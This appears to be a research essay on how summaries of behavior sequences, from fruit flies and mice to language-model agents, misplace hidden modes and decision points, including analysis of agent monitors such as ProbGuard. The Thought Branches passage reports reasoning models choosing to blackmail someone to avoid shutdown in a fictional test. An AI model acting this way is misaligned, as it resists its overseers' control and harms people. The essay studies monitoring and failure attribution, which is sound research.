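Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball means that the event happens. In one version, people have urns with different mixtures and put back each ball they draw. Past draws then help an observer guess the mixture, but they don't change it. In another, everyone starts with the same mixture, and each red draw adds more red balls, which is true state dependence. In a third, someone regularly swaps some of the balls at random, whatever the person drew. Recent draws are then better clues than old ones, although no draw affects later ones. An agent could behave like this if its commands depend on a server that is sometimes overloaded, since the overloads would make its failures and retries cluster in time.

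Pooled counts can't show whether past events changed people's later behavior or people differed to begin with. Earlier studies had tried and failed to measure accident-proneness from the number of accidents per person, and Heckman credits Bates and Neyman with showing in 1951 that researchers need each individual's history. He warns that a regression on pooled histories overstates the effect of the past unless it gives each person a separate baseline. Even separate baselines may not be enough, because the differences between people can change. In his data on the employment of married women, the unmeasured differences faded over time, and models that treated them as permanent misjudged the effect of past work.

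After allowing for these differences, Heckman still found that past employment strongly affected the present employment of women beyond their childbearing years, but the effect was weak for younger women. Procedures that controlled poorly for the differences greatly exaggerated the effect. Language-model agents may well show a similar mixture of true and spurious dependence. Their earlier commands usually remain in context, so one retry could easily make another more likely, but tasks also differ in ways that the labels omit.

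### Long memory in fruit flies

Separating the individuals doesn't always remove the dependence. Berman, Bialek and Shaevitz (2016), in *Predictability and hierarchy in Drosophila behavior*, filmed 59 male fruit flies for an hour each in a nearly featureless arena. Software sorted their movements into 117 behaviors, such as grooming the right wing, and recorded about 640,000 transitions. Markov chains fitted to single transitions implied that a fly's current behavior would stop helping to predict its later behavior after about 30 transitions, but it still helped after about 1,000, or roughly 20 minutes.

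Pooling can't explain this, because Berman and colleagues calculated the memory for each fly before averaging. They concluded that flies have internal states that the labels don't capture and that last much longer than any single behavior. This seems right, since little in the arena could have carried the memory. But the result doesn't show what these states are, or whether they are a few distinct modes or vary continuously.

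Bialek and Shaevitz (2023), in *Long time scales, individual differences, and scale invariance in animal behavior*, used the same recordings to show that the opposite mistake is also possible, because long memory can look like a difference between individuals. Suppose we measure the share of time each fly spends on each behavior and calculate how much these shares vary between flies. With short memory, watching for twice as long halves the part of the variance due to chance. In the fly data, this part shrank so slowly that halving it would require watching for about seven times as long.

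An hour was too short to learn a fly's typical behavior. After an hour, the variance between flies was about five times Bialek and Shaevitz's best estimate of the variance due to true individual differences, which was less than 1% of the total variance in behavior. They got that estimate by extending a curve beyond the hour of data, so longer recordings could change it. Someone who compares two agents from a few long runs could similarly mistake long phases for different temperaments.

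### Too many hidden modes

Analysts who suspect hidden modes often fit a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that an unobserved mode follows a Markov chain and that each observation depends only on the current mode. To choose the number of modes, they fit models with two, three or more modes and compare scores that reward a good fit and penalize extra parameters. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) tested how a slightly wrong model affects this choice.

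They simulated an animal with two modes, a slow one for resting or foraging and a fast one for traveling. In each time interval, the animal switched modes with probability 0.1 and moved a random distance, which averaged 0.5 in the slow mode and 4 in the fast one. They then created seven variants, each changing one detail of this process but keeping two modes. For each variant and the original process, they generated 100 data sets of 5,000 observations and fitted standard models with two to five modes.

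The scores they compared were the Akaike information criterion (AIC), the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and the integrated completed likelihood (ICL). For a model with $p$ parameters, a maximized likelihood $L$ and $T$ observations, the first two are

$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\log L + 2p, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = -2\log L + p\log T,$$

and the analyst picks the model with the lowest score. A third mode adds six parameters here, which costs 12 points with AIC and 51 with BIC. ICL is like BIC but also favors modes whose observations overlap little.

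| What the fitted models ignored | AIC chose two modes | BIC chose two modes | ICL chose two modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large errors in 25 of the 5,000 observations | 0% | 30% | 58% |
| An unusual distribution of distances in the fast mode | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Switching that depends on the time of day | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Differences between ten individuals | 3% | 79% | 96% |
| Time in the fast mode that clusters around a typical length | 0% | 0% | 100% |
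| Switching that depends on the last two modes | 0% | 2% | 92% |
| Distances that drift gradually within a mode | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Nothing (the unaltered process) | 37% | 100% | 100% |

In every other case, the score led to too many modes, usually three with BIC. The extra modes improve the fit because they make up for whatever the model left out. For example, in a Markov chain, the most likely length of a stay in a mode is always one interval. If real stays typically last three intervals, the model can imitate this by passing through two or more modes in a row, even though the animal has only one way of traveling.

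Collecting more data does not solve this problem. The improvement in fit from an extra mode grows in proportion to the length of the record, while BIC's penalty grows only with the logarithm of that length. With a long enough record, BIC will therefore select an extra mode to compensate for even a small error in the model. The number of modes then depends on the analyst's assumptions, much as the grammar needed for Kolen's spinning wheel depended on the number of labels.

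ICL did best in these simulations, partly because the two modes were easy to tell apart. Pohle and colleagues also describe realistic cases in which it does much worse than BIC because the modes produce similar observations, as resting and foraging often do. They doubt that any formal rule can reliably find the right number of modes, and recommend combining the scores with knowledge of the animal and checks of where the model fits badly. They add that an extra mode may be harmless or even useful if the aim is only to forecast.

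For an agent, a few commands that hang for an hour might be the equivalent of measurement errors. An analyst who models the time between steps could infer a "slow mode" that consists only of those delays.

### Mice that do switch strategies

A summary can also miss real modes, so that the mistakes they produce look independent and random. Trained mice make errors even when the right answer is easy to see, in up to 10–20% of trials in some experiments. The traditional explanation is that the mouse occasionally has a lapse, as if it tossed a biased coin before each trial to decide whether to pay attention.

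Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, tested this on 37 mice. In each trial, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side. The analysis covered the first 90 trials of each session and only mice that had learned the task. In the model, a mouse in mode $k$ reports "right" with probability

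$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x\cdot w_k}},$$

where $x$ lists the contrast and side of the pattern, a constant, the mouse's previous choice and the previous correct side. The weights $w_k$ specify how much each of these counts in that mode, and the modes follow a Markov chain. The coin-toss explanation is a special case, with two modes and a chance of lapsing that is the same after every trial.

A model with three modes predicted held-out trials better than the coin-toss model for all 37 mice. The average gain in accuracy was a modest 2.8 percentage points, but over many trials that is strong evidence. For one mouse with 900 held-out trials, the three-mode model made the observed choices about $10^{24}$ times as probable as the coin-toss model did. Most mice had an "engaged" mode, in which they mainly followed the pattern, and two others in which they favored the left or the right. The mouse with 900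 held-out trials was right in 90% of trials when engaged and in about 60% otherwise.

The modes also lasted for many trials. A typical spell of engagement was 24 trials and a typical biased spell was 12 or 13, while a coin-toss model with a 20% lapse rate predicts lapses averaging 1.25 trials. The mice switched modes during 83% of the 2,017 sessions. Ashwood and colleagues fitted each mouse separately and saw switches within sessions, so differences between mice or between days cannot account for the modes.

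The usual summary of such an experiment, a curve that plots the share of "right" responses against the contrast, would not have shown any of this. Ashwood and colleagues constructed a three-mode example whose curve is indistinguishable from that of the coin-toss model. An overseer who reports only an agent's error rate at each level of difficulty would miss such modes too.

These modes could still be artifacts like the ones in the simulated animals. Good prediction on held-out trials doesn't rule this out, because extra modes can improve prediction by absorbing an error in the model. Pohle and colleagues note that for large samples this kind of test tends to agree with AIC. Ashwood and colleagues chose three modes partly for simplicity, though accuracy kept rising slightly with four and five, so the exact number deserves little weight.

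The evidence for lasting modes of some kind is stronger. A rival model in which the weights drift gradually did worse for every mouse. When Ashwood and colleagues simulated mice whose weights did drift, the two models did about equally well, so the method doesn't automatically favor distinct modes. Response times, which the model never used, also differed between engaged and biased trials in all 37 mice, with the slowest responses in the biased modes.

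Later work supports the same conclusion. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links similar modes in mice trained on a hearing or visual task to bodily signs that an observer can measure independently. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* cites evidence that mice rely on different neural circuits in different modes. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* used a different hidden-mode model and found similar modes in rats, but this is weaker support because both models have distinct modes built in.

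### Different hidden structures with the same labels

Even an unlimited record of labels may be unable to show which hidden structure is real. The reading agent chose between a short file and a long one and then stayed in state B or C until it returned to writing. Two other agents have different transitions but produce exactly the same sequences of "write" and "read":

| | Chooses a file at the start | Can get sidetracked | Gets sidetracked and has to recover |
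|---|---|---|---|
| Starts reading in | B or C, equally often | B | B |
| From B: write / stay / go to C | 0.9 / 0.1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.18 / 0.32 |
| From C: write / stay / go to B | 0.1 / 0.9 / 0 | 0.1 / 0.9 / 0 | 0 / 0.82 / 0.18 |

The chance of writing next falls from page to page in exactly the same way for all three agents. If every run starts with writing, no statistic computed from the labels can tell the three apart. But the agents suggest different remedies for long spells of reading. An overseer could give the agent in the first column shorter files. The other two start every spell in the same way and might need an interruption after the first page.

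Gilbert (1959), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, counted how much the labels can reveal. If a chain has $N$ full states, and $n_z$ of them have the label $z$, the labels determine at most

$$N^2 - \sum_z n_z^2$$

of its $N(N-1)$ free probabilities. For three states with two labels, that is four out of six. For 1,000 states divided equally among ten labels, it is 900,000 out of 999,000, so 99,000 remain unknown however long the record. Ito, Amari and Kobayashi (1992), in *Identifiability of hidden Markov information sources and their minimum degrees of freedom*, solved the related problem of deciding when two given chains produce the same label process. An analyst with two specific theories of an agent can therefore work out in advance whether any amount of labeled data could decide between them.

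Biologists have struggled with this for decades in the study of ion channels, proteins that open and close tiny pores in a cell's membrane. A recording shows when the channel is open or closed, but the protein has several shapes for each. Researchers often fit a diagram of hidden states and interpret each one as a shape. Siekmann (2025), in *Modelling ion channels with a view towards identifiability*, explains why this is risky, building on a 1989 paper by Kienker. If the matrix $Q$ holds the rates of moving between the hidden states, then

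$$Q' = S^{-1} Q S$$

produces the same openings and closings for any invertible matrix $S$ that mixes open states only with open states and closed ones only with closed ones. The new matrix also has to make sense as a set of rates, so none of them can be negative and each row has to balance.

Siekmann shows that two different diagrams, each with one open state and two closed states, can produce the same recording. Both closed states lead to the open state in the first diagram, while in the second the closed states form a line and only the nearer one leads to the open state. If all three states connect to one another, infinitely many sets of rates give the same recording. Choosing a diagram with few enough rates avoids this problem, but several diagrams may still fit equally well, each suggesting a different mechanism.

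Siekmann recommends collecting other kinds of data, such as the channel's response to a sudden change in the concentration of a molecule that controls it. For software agents, the missing information may already be in the log. If the reading agent's log records which files it opened, we could use their lengths to check whether its long spells of reading come from long files.

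## Why can a summary show an agent's decision at the wrong step?

A diagram shows where the labels of different runs first diverge, but the choice that caused the difference may have come much earlier. For example, three reading agents had identical labels, but one decided how long to keep reading when it picked a file, while the others decided on a later page.

### Branch points and commitment points

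Suppose a coding agent checks at step 1 whether a project has tests. At steps 2 to 5 it reads and edits files, and these steps have the same labels in every run. At step 6 it runs the tests if the project has any, and otherwise submits its work. If 60% of projects have tests, the diagram has one branch point, just before step 6, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the agent seems to decide at step 6 whether to test.

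In replays from step 2, the agent would always run the tests if the project has them and always submit if it doesn't. Replays from the start would give the same result, because the full state includes the project's files. The task therefore determines the outcome before the agent does anything. At step 1 the agent learns whether the project has tests, and at step 6 it acts on this.

Two other agents could produce the same diagram on projects that all have tests. One writes a plan at step 3, and random sampling of its words puts testing in the plan 60% of the time. The other makes a random choice at step 6 with the same odds. For a run that ended in testing, replay would separate the three agents:

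| Share of reruns that test, if replay starts after | The task settles it | The plan at step 3 settles it | The agent chooses at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 (the start) | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Step 2 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Step 4 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Step 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To define the commitment point, let $q_t$ be the probability of a given outcome when we know the full state $X_t$ after step $t$. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, a run's commitment point is the earliest step $t$ such that

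$$q_s \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \ge t,$$

where the outcome is the one that the run actually reached. The commitment points of the three agents are steps 0, 3 and 6. An observer who has only the labels would assign a probability of 0.6 until step 6 for all three.

Averaged over everything that might happen next, the probability stays the same:

$$E[q_{t+1} \mid X_t] = q_t$$

A step that raises the probability of success in some runs must lower it in others. A step whose result was certain in advance doesn't change the probability, even if success depends on that step.

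The tolerance is a convention. *How Path Integral Diffusion Decides a Finite Spin Glass* (2026), a physics paper about random paths toward the states of a disordered magnet, counts a path as committed when the probability of its final group of states first exceeds 0.9, leaving at most a 10% chance that it ends elsewhere. Before that, the probability can rise and fall back, so a large early jump is not necessarily a commitment.

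### Choices inside long segments

Summaries often join many steps into one segment, such as "explore" for a long series of file reads. If the agent adopts a wrong idea halfway through a segment, the summary can't show a difference until that segment ends.

Summaries of coding agents' runs seem to often show the decision at the wrong step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted an agent many times from intermediate points of 47 failed runs and measured how often it then succeeded. They call the step where this success rate dropped most the decisive step. In the median run, it came 28% of the way through, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. About 81% of the decisive steps were reads, compared with 75% of all steps, so knowing that a step was a read hardly helped to identify it as decisive. In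 one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code, and its successes fell from 9 in 32 restarts to none in 32. A summary that labeled all of these reads "explore" would make the failure appear to start later, with an edit or a failed test.

Condensing a diagram after fitting it can also hide choices. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) identifies decision points from Markov chains, each learned from 20 simplified records, and warns that condensing a chain can merge important steps into a larger state.

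### Labels written with hindsight

A person or language model that labels steps after reading the whole transcript can make a choice appear too early. For example, the agent that chooses at random at step 6 reads a file at step 2. A labeler who knows how each run ended might call that step "preparing to test" in some runs and "finishing up" in others. The fitted chain would then branch at step 2 and predict step 6 with certainty. Checking the chain on new runs would not reveal the mistake if the labeler had also read those runs to the end. Labeling each step using only the record up to that step avoids this problem.

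Selecting runs by their outcome distorts choice probabilities in a similar way. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to describe the actions of runs that eventually succeed. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $q(s,a)$ is the chance of success after that action and $h(s)$ is the overall chance of success, then

$$P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, q(s,a)}{h(s)}.$$

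Suppose an agent opens file A or file B with equal probability and succeeds 90% of the time after A but only 30% after B. On average, it will have opened A in 75% of its successful runs and B in 87.5% of its failed runs. An analyst who collects only failures might report that the agent strongly prefers B, although it has no preference.

### Splitting and merging similar options

Estimated choice probabilities also depend on which actions count as separate options. A common model of choice, Luce's rule from 1959, gives each option a positive value $v$ and sets

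$$P(a) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_b v(b)}.$$

Under Luce's rule, the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available. The standard counterexample is a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. Suppose the bus company paints half its buses blue. If the two colors count as separate options, each with the same value as before, the rule predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time. A commuter who doesn't care about color would still drive half the time.

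*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) traces this kind of objection to a 1960 review by Gérard Debreu. It notes that softmax, the formula language models use to turn scores into probabilities, has the same property as Luce's rule. In Amos Tversky's 1972 alternative, a person picks a feature and eliminates the options that lack it, so similar options mainly take probability from each other.

For a summary of an agent, the problem arises when someone uses the fitted probabilities to predict the effect of a change. Suppose an agent submits half of the time and otherwise runs tests, using tool A or tool B equally often. An overseer then blocks tool A:

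| | Tool A | Tool B | Submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed before the block | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Predicted by Luce's rule | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Predicted if the agent first decides whether to test | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both models fit the original counts perfectly. To tell which is right, the overseer would have to block a tool or find other evidence of how the agent chooses. Splitting the tools also raises the entropy at this branch point from 1 bit to 1.5 bits, even though it is no harder to predict whether the agent will test.

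Sometimes a summary should keep the tools separate. If tool B skips tests that failed before, an overseer may need to see which tool the agent chose.

Whole trajectories make the problem worse because so many of them are near-copies. If a robot can pass a table by a hundred nearly identical paths on the left or one on the right, and all are equally good, Luce's rule gives a 99% probability that it passes on the left. *LESS is More* (2020) addresses this for models of human behavior. It starts from an "attribute rule", in which a person first picks an attribute and then an option that has it, and extends this rule to trajectories whose features vary continuously.

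### Resampling a model's reasoning

A single step of a language-model agent can contain a long stretch of reasoning. Researchers have looked for commitment points inside this reasoning by stopping a model partway, sampling many continuations and comparing how they end.

An early example is Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, who studied GPT-3.5, a model that was already old. They took one answer to each question. At each token, they tried up to ten alternatives that had a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. Weighting the results by their probabilities gave an outcome distribution for every position in the answer. They then used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in 30 questions from each of seven tasks:

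| Task | Answers with at least one abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% |
| Questions that require several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice algebra | 30% |
| School mathematics | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 0% |

In one answer, the correct actress remained the most likely result until the 34th token, where the model wrote another actress's name and the wrong answer became almost certain. Measuring the model's confidence only at the end would have given nearly 100%, compared with about 40% at the start. Some changes came at tokens that few observers would label, such as an opening parenthesis.

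In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of whole sentences instead of tokens. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 144 sentences. They ran 100 continuations from each sentence and compared the final answers with those from runs in which the model had replaced that sentence with one that had a different meaning. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had larger effects on the final answers than calculations did.

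A method that takes less compute, interrupting the model and forcing it to answer at once, ranked calculations highest instead. In one problem, which asks how many binary digits a certain number has, the model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until sentence 13, where it began to convert the number to decimal. From there, most continuations reached the correct answer, 19. Forced answers didn't show this change at sentence 13 because the model hadn't done the conversion yet. Resampling shows where the model's reasoning is likely to lead, which can differ from what it could answer if stopped at that point. A calculation may therefore change the forced answer a great deal even though an earlier plan made that calculation inevitable.

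*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses forced choices to study an agent that moves around a grid to collect a key and reach a goal. It defines commitment as the point after which the agent's preferred move stays the same for the rest of its reasoning. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. Where the text stated a choice explicitly, the preference had settled before the statement in 99.87% of cases, by a median of 523 tokens. A summary that dates a decision by its announcement would therefore place it too late. But the method shows only when the forced choice stopped changing, and full continuations might have shown that the outcome was settled even earlier.

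Removing a sentence is also a weak test if the model writes the same thing later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the removed idea no longer reappeared. They tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after a few attempts, and removing them barely changed whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects. An observer who used the stated motive to locate the decision would have picked the wrong sentences.

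Some decisions may have no definite commitment point. In the same paper, Macar and colleagues used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a model more likely to give a wrong answer. They selected reasoning that never mentioned the hint, copied progressively longer parts of it into prompts without the hint, and sampled 100 answers each time. The share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. In such cases, the step at which the probability crosses 90% depends more on the choice of threshold than on any particular event in the reasoning.

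### Finding the step where an agent failed

Developers want to know which step caused a failure, and researchers have built benchmarks to test methods that find it automatically. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failures from systems in which several language-model agents work together. The paper defines a decisive error as an action whose correction would turn the failure into a success, and the goal is to find the earliest one. Three experts labeled the failures by reading the logs and discussing doubtful cases. They were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

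The best method based on GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would find the step 11.6% of the time, averaged over the dataset's two parts. Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a step accuracy of 52.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra on the part with short, automatically generated systems, and 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the part with longer runs from a hand-built system. The second figure is 11 correct answers out of 28, so small differences between models mean little.

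Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how an error spreads between steps. Their method identifies the step that caused the failure more accurately than the previous best, by 4.4 points on the short runs and 3.45 on the long ones. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, follow the records that agents hand to each other. Their method beat ten others on Who&When and on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failures that average 156 steps. Both groups stress that an error can become visible long after the step that caused it.

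The labels in the Who&When benchmark come from experts who read the finished logs, not from rerunning the systems, so high accuracy on it means agreement with those experts. Injected failures are a firmer reference because researchers know where they put the error. *BLADE* (2026) includes both natural and injected failures in its tests.

Shen and colleagues compared such judgments with replay. They asked four language models to name the first mistake in each of their 47 failed runs. Of the 188 answers, 26 were "no mistake" and only 7 named the decisive step. At 66% of the steps the models named, the agent's chance of success didn't drop. The newest models also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator flagged at most one of those ten, but Shen and colleagues could check 10 of the steps the annotator named, and at 5 of them the chance of success didn't drop either.

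Some of this disagreement comes from a difference in definitions. Suppose an agent always skips a useful check at step 3 and then succeeds or fails by luck at step 20. If making the check would have saved a failed run, skipping it is a decisive error by Zhang and colleagues' definition. But because the agent always skips the check, its chance of success doesn't change at step 3. In a failed run, that chance drops only at step 20. A developer who wants to improve the agent should look at step 3, while a program that decides when to restart it should use the drop at step 20.

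But the definitions can't explain everything, because even the two most similar models among the judges named the same step in only 21 of 57 runs, including successful ones. Noise in the replays is also a limitation. Most checks used 16 restarts on each side of a step, which is too few to detect a small drop, although only 4 of the 95 distinct steps the judges named showed a drop of 0.2 or more.

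A run may also have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps. Even the full replay procedure found the exact decisive step in only 28% of Shen and colleagues' tests on simulated results. They could more reliably identify a point of no return, after which they were 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%. This point came a median of six steps after the decisive step.

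### When a branch point is still useful

One might object that an overseer often doesn't need to know where the agent made its choice. A rule that blocks the submission of untested work at step 6 works for all three agents described above. A branch point can also be the first place where the available records allow a forecast. *Divergent Paths* (2026) predicts from unfinished runs whether an agent will succeed. When it stopped runs early at a confidence threshold of 80%, its predictions were right about three-quarters of the time, and making them didn't require knowing what caused the outcome.

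Retrying a late step can also help. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), sampling a new tool call from the same point in a failed attempt recovered about 15% of the groups of attempts that had originally failed. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) tries several continuations of a game and keeps the best one in full. In the main test, choosing only the best first action would have captured 10.6% of the benefit. Most of the gain came from selecting a lucky result of a decision the agent had already made. This works in a game that a program can copy and rewind, but an overseer usually can't undo a real email or payment that turned out badly.

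The objection therefore holds for blocking an action and for forecasting under familiar conditions. It is weaker for interventions that try to change the agent's choice. Resampling at step 6 would change the behavior of the agent that chooses there, but not of the one that follows its plan or the one that has no tests to run. The 60% forecast would also fail if the mix of projects changed, while an observer who recorded the result of step 1 could still predict every run.

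Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting an agent when a fresh run had a clearly better chance than continuing would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. They estimated that restarting at the step a judge named would instead lower it by 3 to 8 points, partly because the restarts came too late and partly because they would have interrupted runs that were going to succeed. The first estimate assumes that restarts never interrupt such runs. In a partial check with 240 real restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued.

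## How do current summaries of language-model agents handle these problems?

Several recent systems represent a language model's steps as a Markov chain or a Markov decision process. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the reasoning that models write before they answer. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that intervenes when a fitted chain predicts danger. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of states, which developers had to make by hand in AgentGuard, an earlier monitor. ATLAS (Lopez-Miguel and colleagues) learns chains from an agent that tests computer security, and condenses its diagrams after fitting them.

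| | Input | Label | Fitted model | What the evaluation checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Reasoning steps from three small models | One of five clusters | First-order chain | Whether simulated runs visit the clusters in the right order |
| Wang and colleagues (ProbGuard) | States of a simulated car or household agent | Answers to a list of yes-or-no questions | First-order chain | Early warnings, false alarms, unsafe runs and completed tasks |
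| Koohestani and colleagues (TriCEGAR) | Program variables saved at each tool call | A branch of a decision tree | Markov decision process | Detection of planted anomalies |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (ATLAS) | Commands and their output | A category for the action and one for its result | Chain whose states can depend on earlier labels | Whether advice from the chain helps smaller models |

None of these evaluations tests whether earlier labels would improve the model's predictions, though the pipeline in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes tests of fit.

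### Clusters that may follow position in the text

Yu and colleagues split each model's answer at markers such as "Step 1:". The model has an internal vector for every token, which they reduce to 128 numbers. If $X_t$ is the matrix with one row for each token in step $t$, they compute

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + X_t^\top X_t$$

and describe the step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of $G_t$, which measure how far the token vectors extend in their main directions. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the steps into five clusters with similar eigenvalues.

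Because $G_t$ adds up all the steps so far, these numbers describe the text up to step $t$ rather than step $t$ alone. They also can't fall. For any vector $v$, $v^\top X_t^\top X_t v = \lVert X_t v \rVert^2 \ge 0$, so the added matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Weyl's inequality says that adding a symmetric matrix $B$ to another one, $A$, raises each eigenvalue by at least the smallest eigenvalue of $B$:

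$$\lambda_i(A+B) \ge \lambda_i(A) + \lambda_{\min}(B), \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda_i(G_t) \ge \lambda_i(G_{t-1}) \text{ for every } i.$$

Each token adds the squared length of its vector to the sum of all 128 eigenvalues, so the sum works roughly as a count of the tokens so far.

Suppose a model wrote the same step ten times, with the same vectors each time. After step $t$, every eigenvalue would be $t$ times its value after step 1. With five clusters, k-means would group steps 1 and 2, steps 3 and 4, and so on. The diagram would then show five stages of reasoning, even though the model had only repeated one step.

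The method itself may also make the arrows point forward. If each eigenvalue of one cluster's center is at least as large as the matching eigenvalue of another's, a text that becomes closer to the larger center can never go back to being closer to the smaller one.

That the clusters follow position is an inference from the method, because Yu and colleagues don't measure how well position alone predicts the cluster. But their results fit it. These are the average step numbers of the five clusters for the Llama model, in order, on three sets of questions:

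| Cluster | Social situations | Everyday knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Second | 1.58 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| Third | 2.14 | 2.07 | 2.06 |
| Fourth | 3.09 | 3.06 | 3.15 |
| Latest | 6.47 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

Yu and colleagues take the recurrence of similar clusters across subjects as a sign that the method generalizes. In one model, however, the average positions of the clusters for arithmetic and for reasoning about people match to within a tenth of a step, which would be odd if the clusters reflected content. The earlier clusters vary more in the other two models, but the latest cluster has an average position between 6.35 and 6.56 in all nine combinations of model and subject.

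The clusters' names are also hard to reconcile with their positions. On the social questions, the Llama cluster named "answer synthesis" has an average position of 2.1, earlier than "scenario description" at 3.1.

Yu and colleagues checked the chain by simulating ten-step sequences and comparing the order of the clusters' average positions with the real order. The orders matched in seven of the nine combinations, but this test is easy to pass if the clusters follow position. The average positions themselves did not match. In the simulations, the latest cluster's average position was between 3.0 and 4.7, well below the real figure.

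Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, use the same accumulating matrix with seven clusters to study how much effort a model spends on each kind of step. They measure effort by how much the similarities between a step's tokens change from one layer of the network to the next. In two of their three models, the last cluster often had the highest effort, and wrong answers went with lower effort in certain clusters. If the clusters follow position, these are really findings about early and late parts of a text, and some of the difference between right and wrong answers may come from their length. Length was certainly informative. On one set of true-or-false questions, the number of tokens alone detected the Llama model's wrong answers better than the effort measure combined with that number, with F1 scores of 0.58 and 0.49. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed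 errors and false alarms.)

### What ProbGuard's probabilities measure

For a household agent, ProbGuard might label each step by whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. Wang and colleagues fit a chain to 30 runs of each task. At every step, the monitor computes the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe label, and it intervenes if this probability is below a threshold.

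The household agent used GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, a setting that always picks the most probable token. Its policy should be deterministic, apart from rounding effects like those Yuan and colleagues measured. Most of the randomness in the chain must therefore come from somewhere else.

Aggregation is one likely source of the apparent randomness. In Wang and colleagues' example diagram, when the agent is in the kitchen with the stove off, it turns the stove on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.85%. An agent that always spent five steps preparing and turned the stove on at the sixth would produce almost the same rate, 1/6, because the label omits how far the task has progressed. The simulated home may also add some randomness if it responds differently from run to run.

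The fitting method adds uncertainty of its own. So that a transition missing from 30 runs doesn't count as impossible, Wang and colleagues add one to the count of every transition that the rules of the domain allow:

$$\hat p(z' \mid z) = \frac{n(z,z') + 1}{n(z) + k(z)}$$

Here $n(z,z')$ is the number of observed moves from $z$ to $z'$, $n(z)$ is the number of moves from $z$ to any label, and $k(z)$ is the number of labels that may follow $z$. Suppose the agent passes through a label once in each of 30 runs and always moves on safely, but the rules also allow one unsafe label to follow. The fitted chance of danger is then 1/32. With four such labels in a row, the estimated probability of staying safe is $(31/32)^4 = 0.88$. That is below ProbGuard's strictest threshold of 0.9, so the monitor would intervene at that threshold even though the agent was safe in every run. Caution is reasonable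 with so few records, but the estimated risk comes from the shortage of data, not from anything the agent did.

The monitor can still be useful. Without it, 40.6% of household runs were unsafe and 59.4% completed the task, or 68 unsafe runs for every 100 completed. When the monitor halted runs at the 0.9 threshold, these shares fell to 2.6% and 10.4%, or 25 unsafe runs for every 100 completed. Halting runs at random before they began would have left the ratio at 68, so the labels contain information about danger, although this doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate.

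Wang and colleagues measured false alarms in a driving simulator where neural networks and hand-written rules controlled the car and no language model was involved. On safe runs, the false-alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The 0.7 threshold also gave the longest average warning before a violation, 38.66 seconds, compared with at most 15.84 seconds at 0.3.

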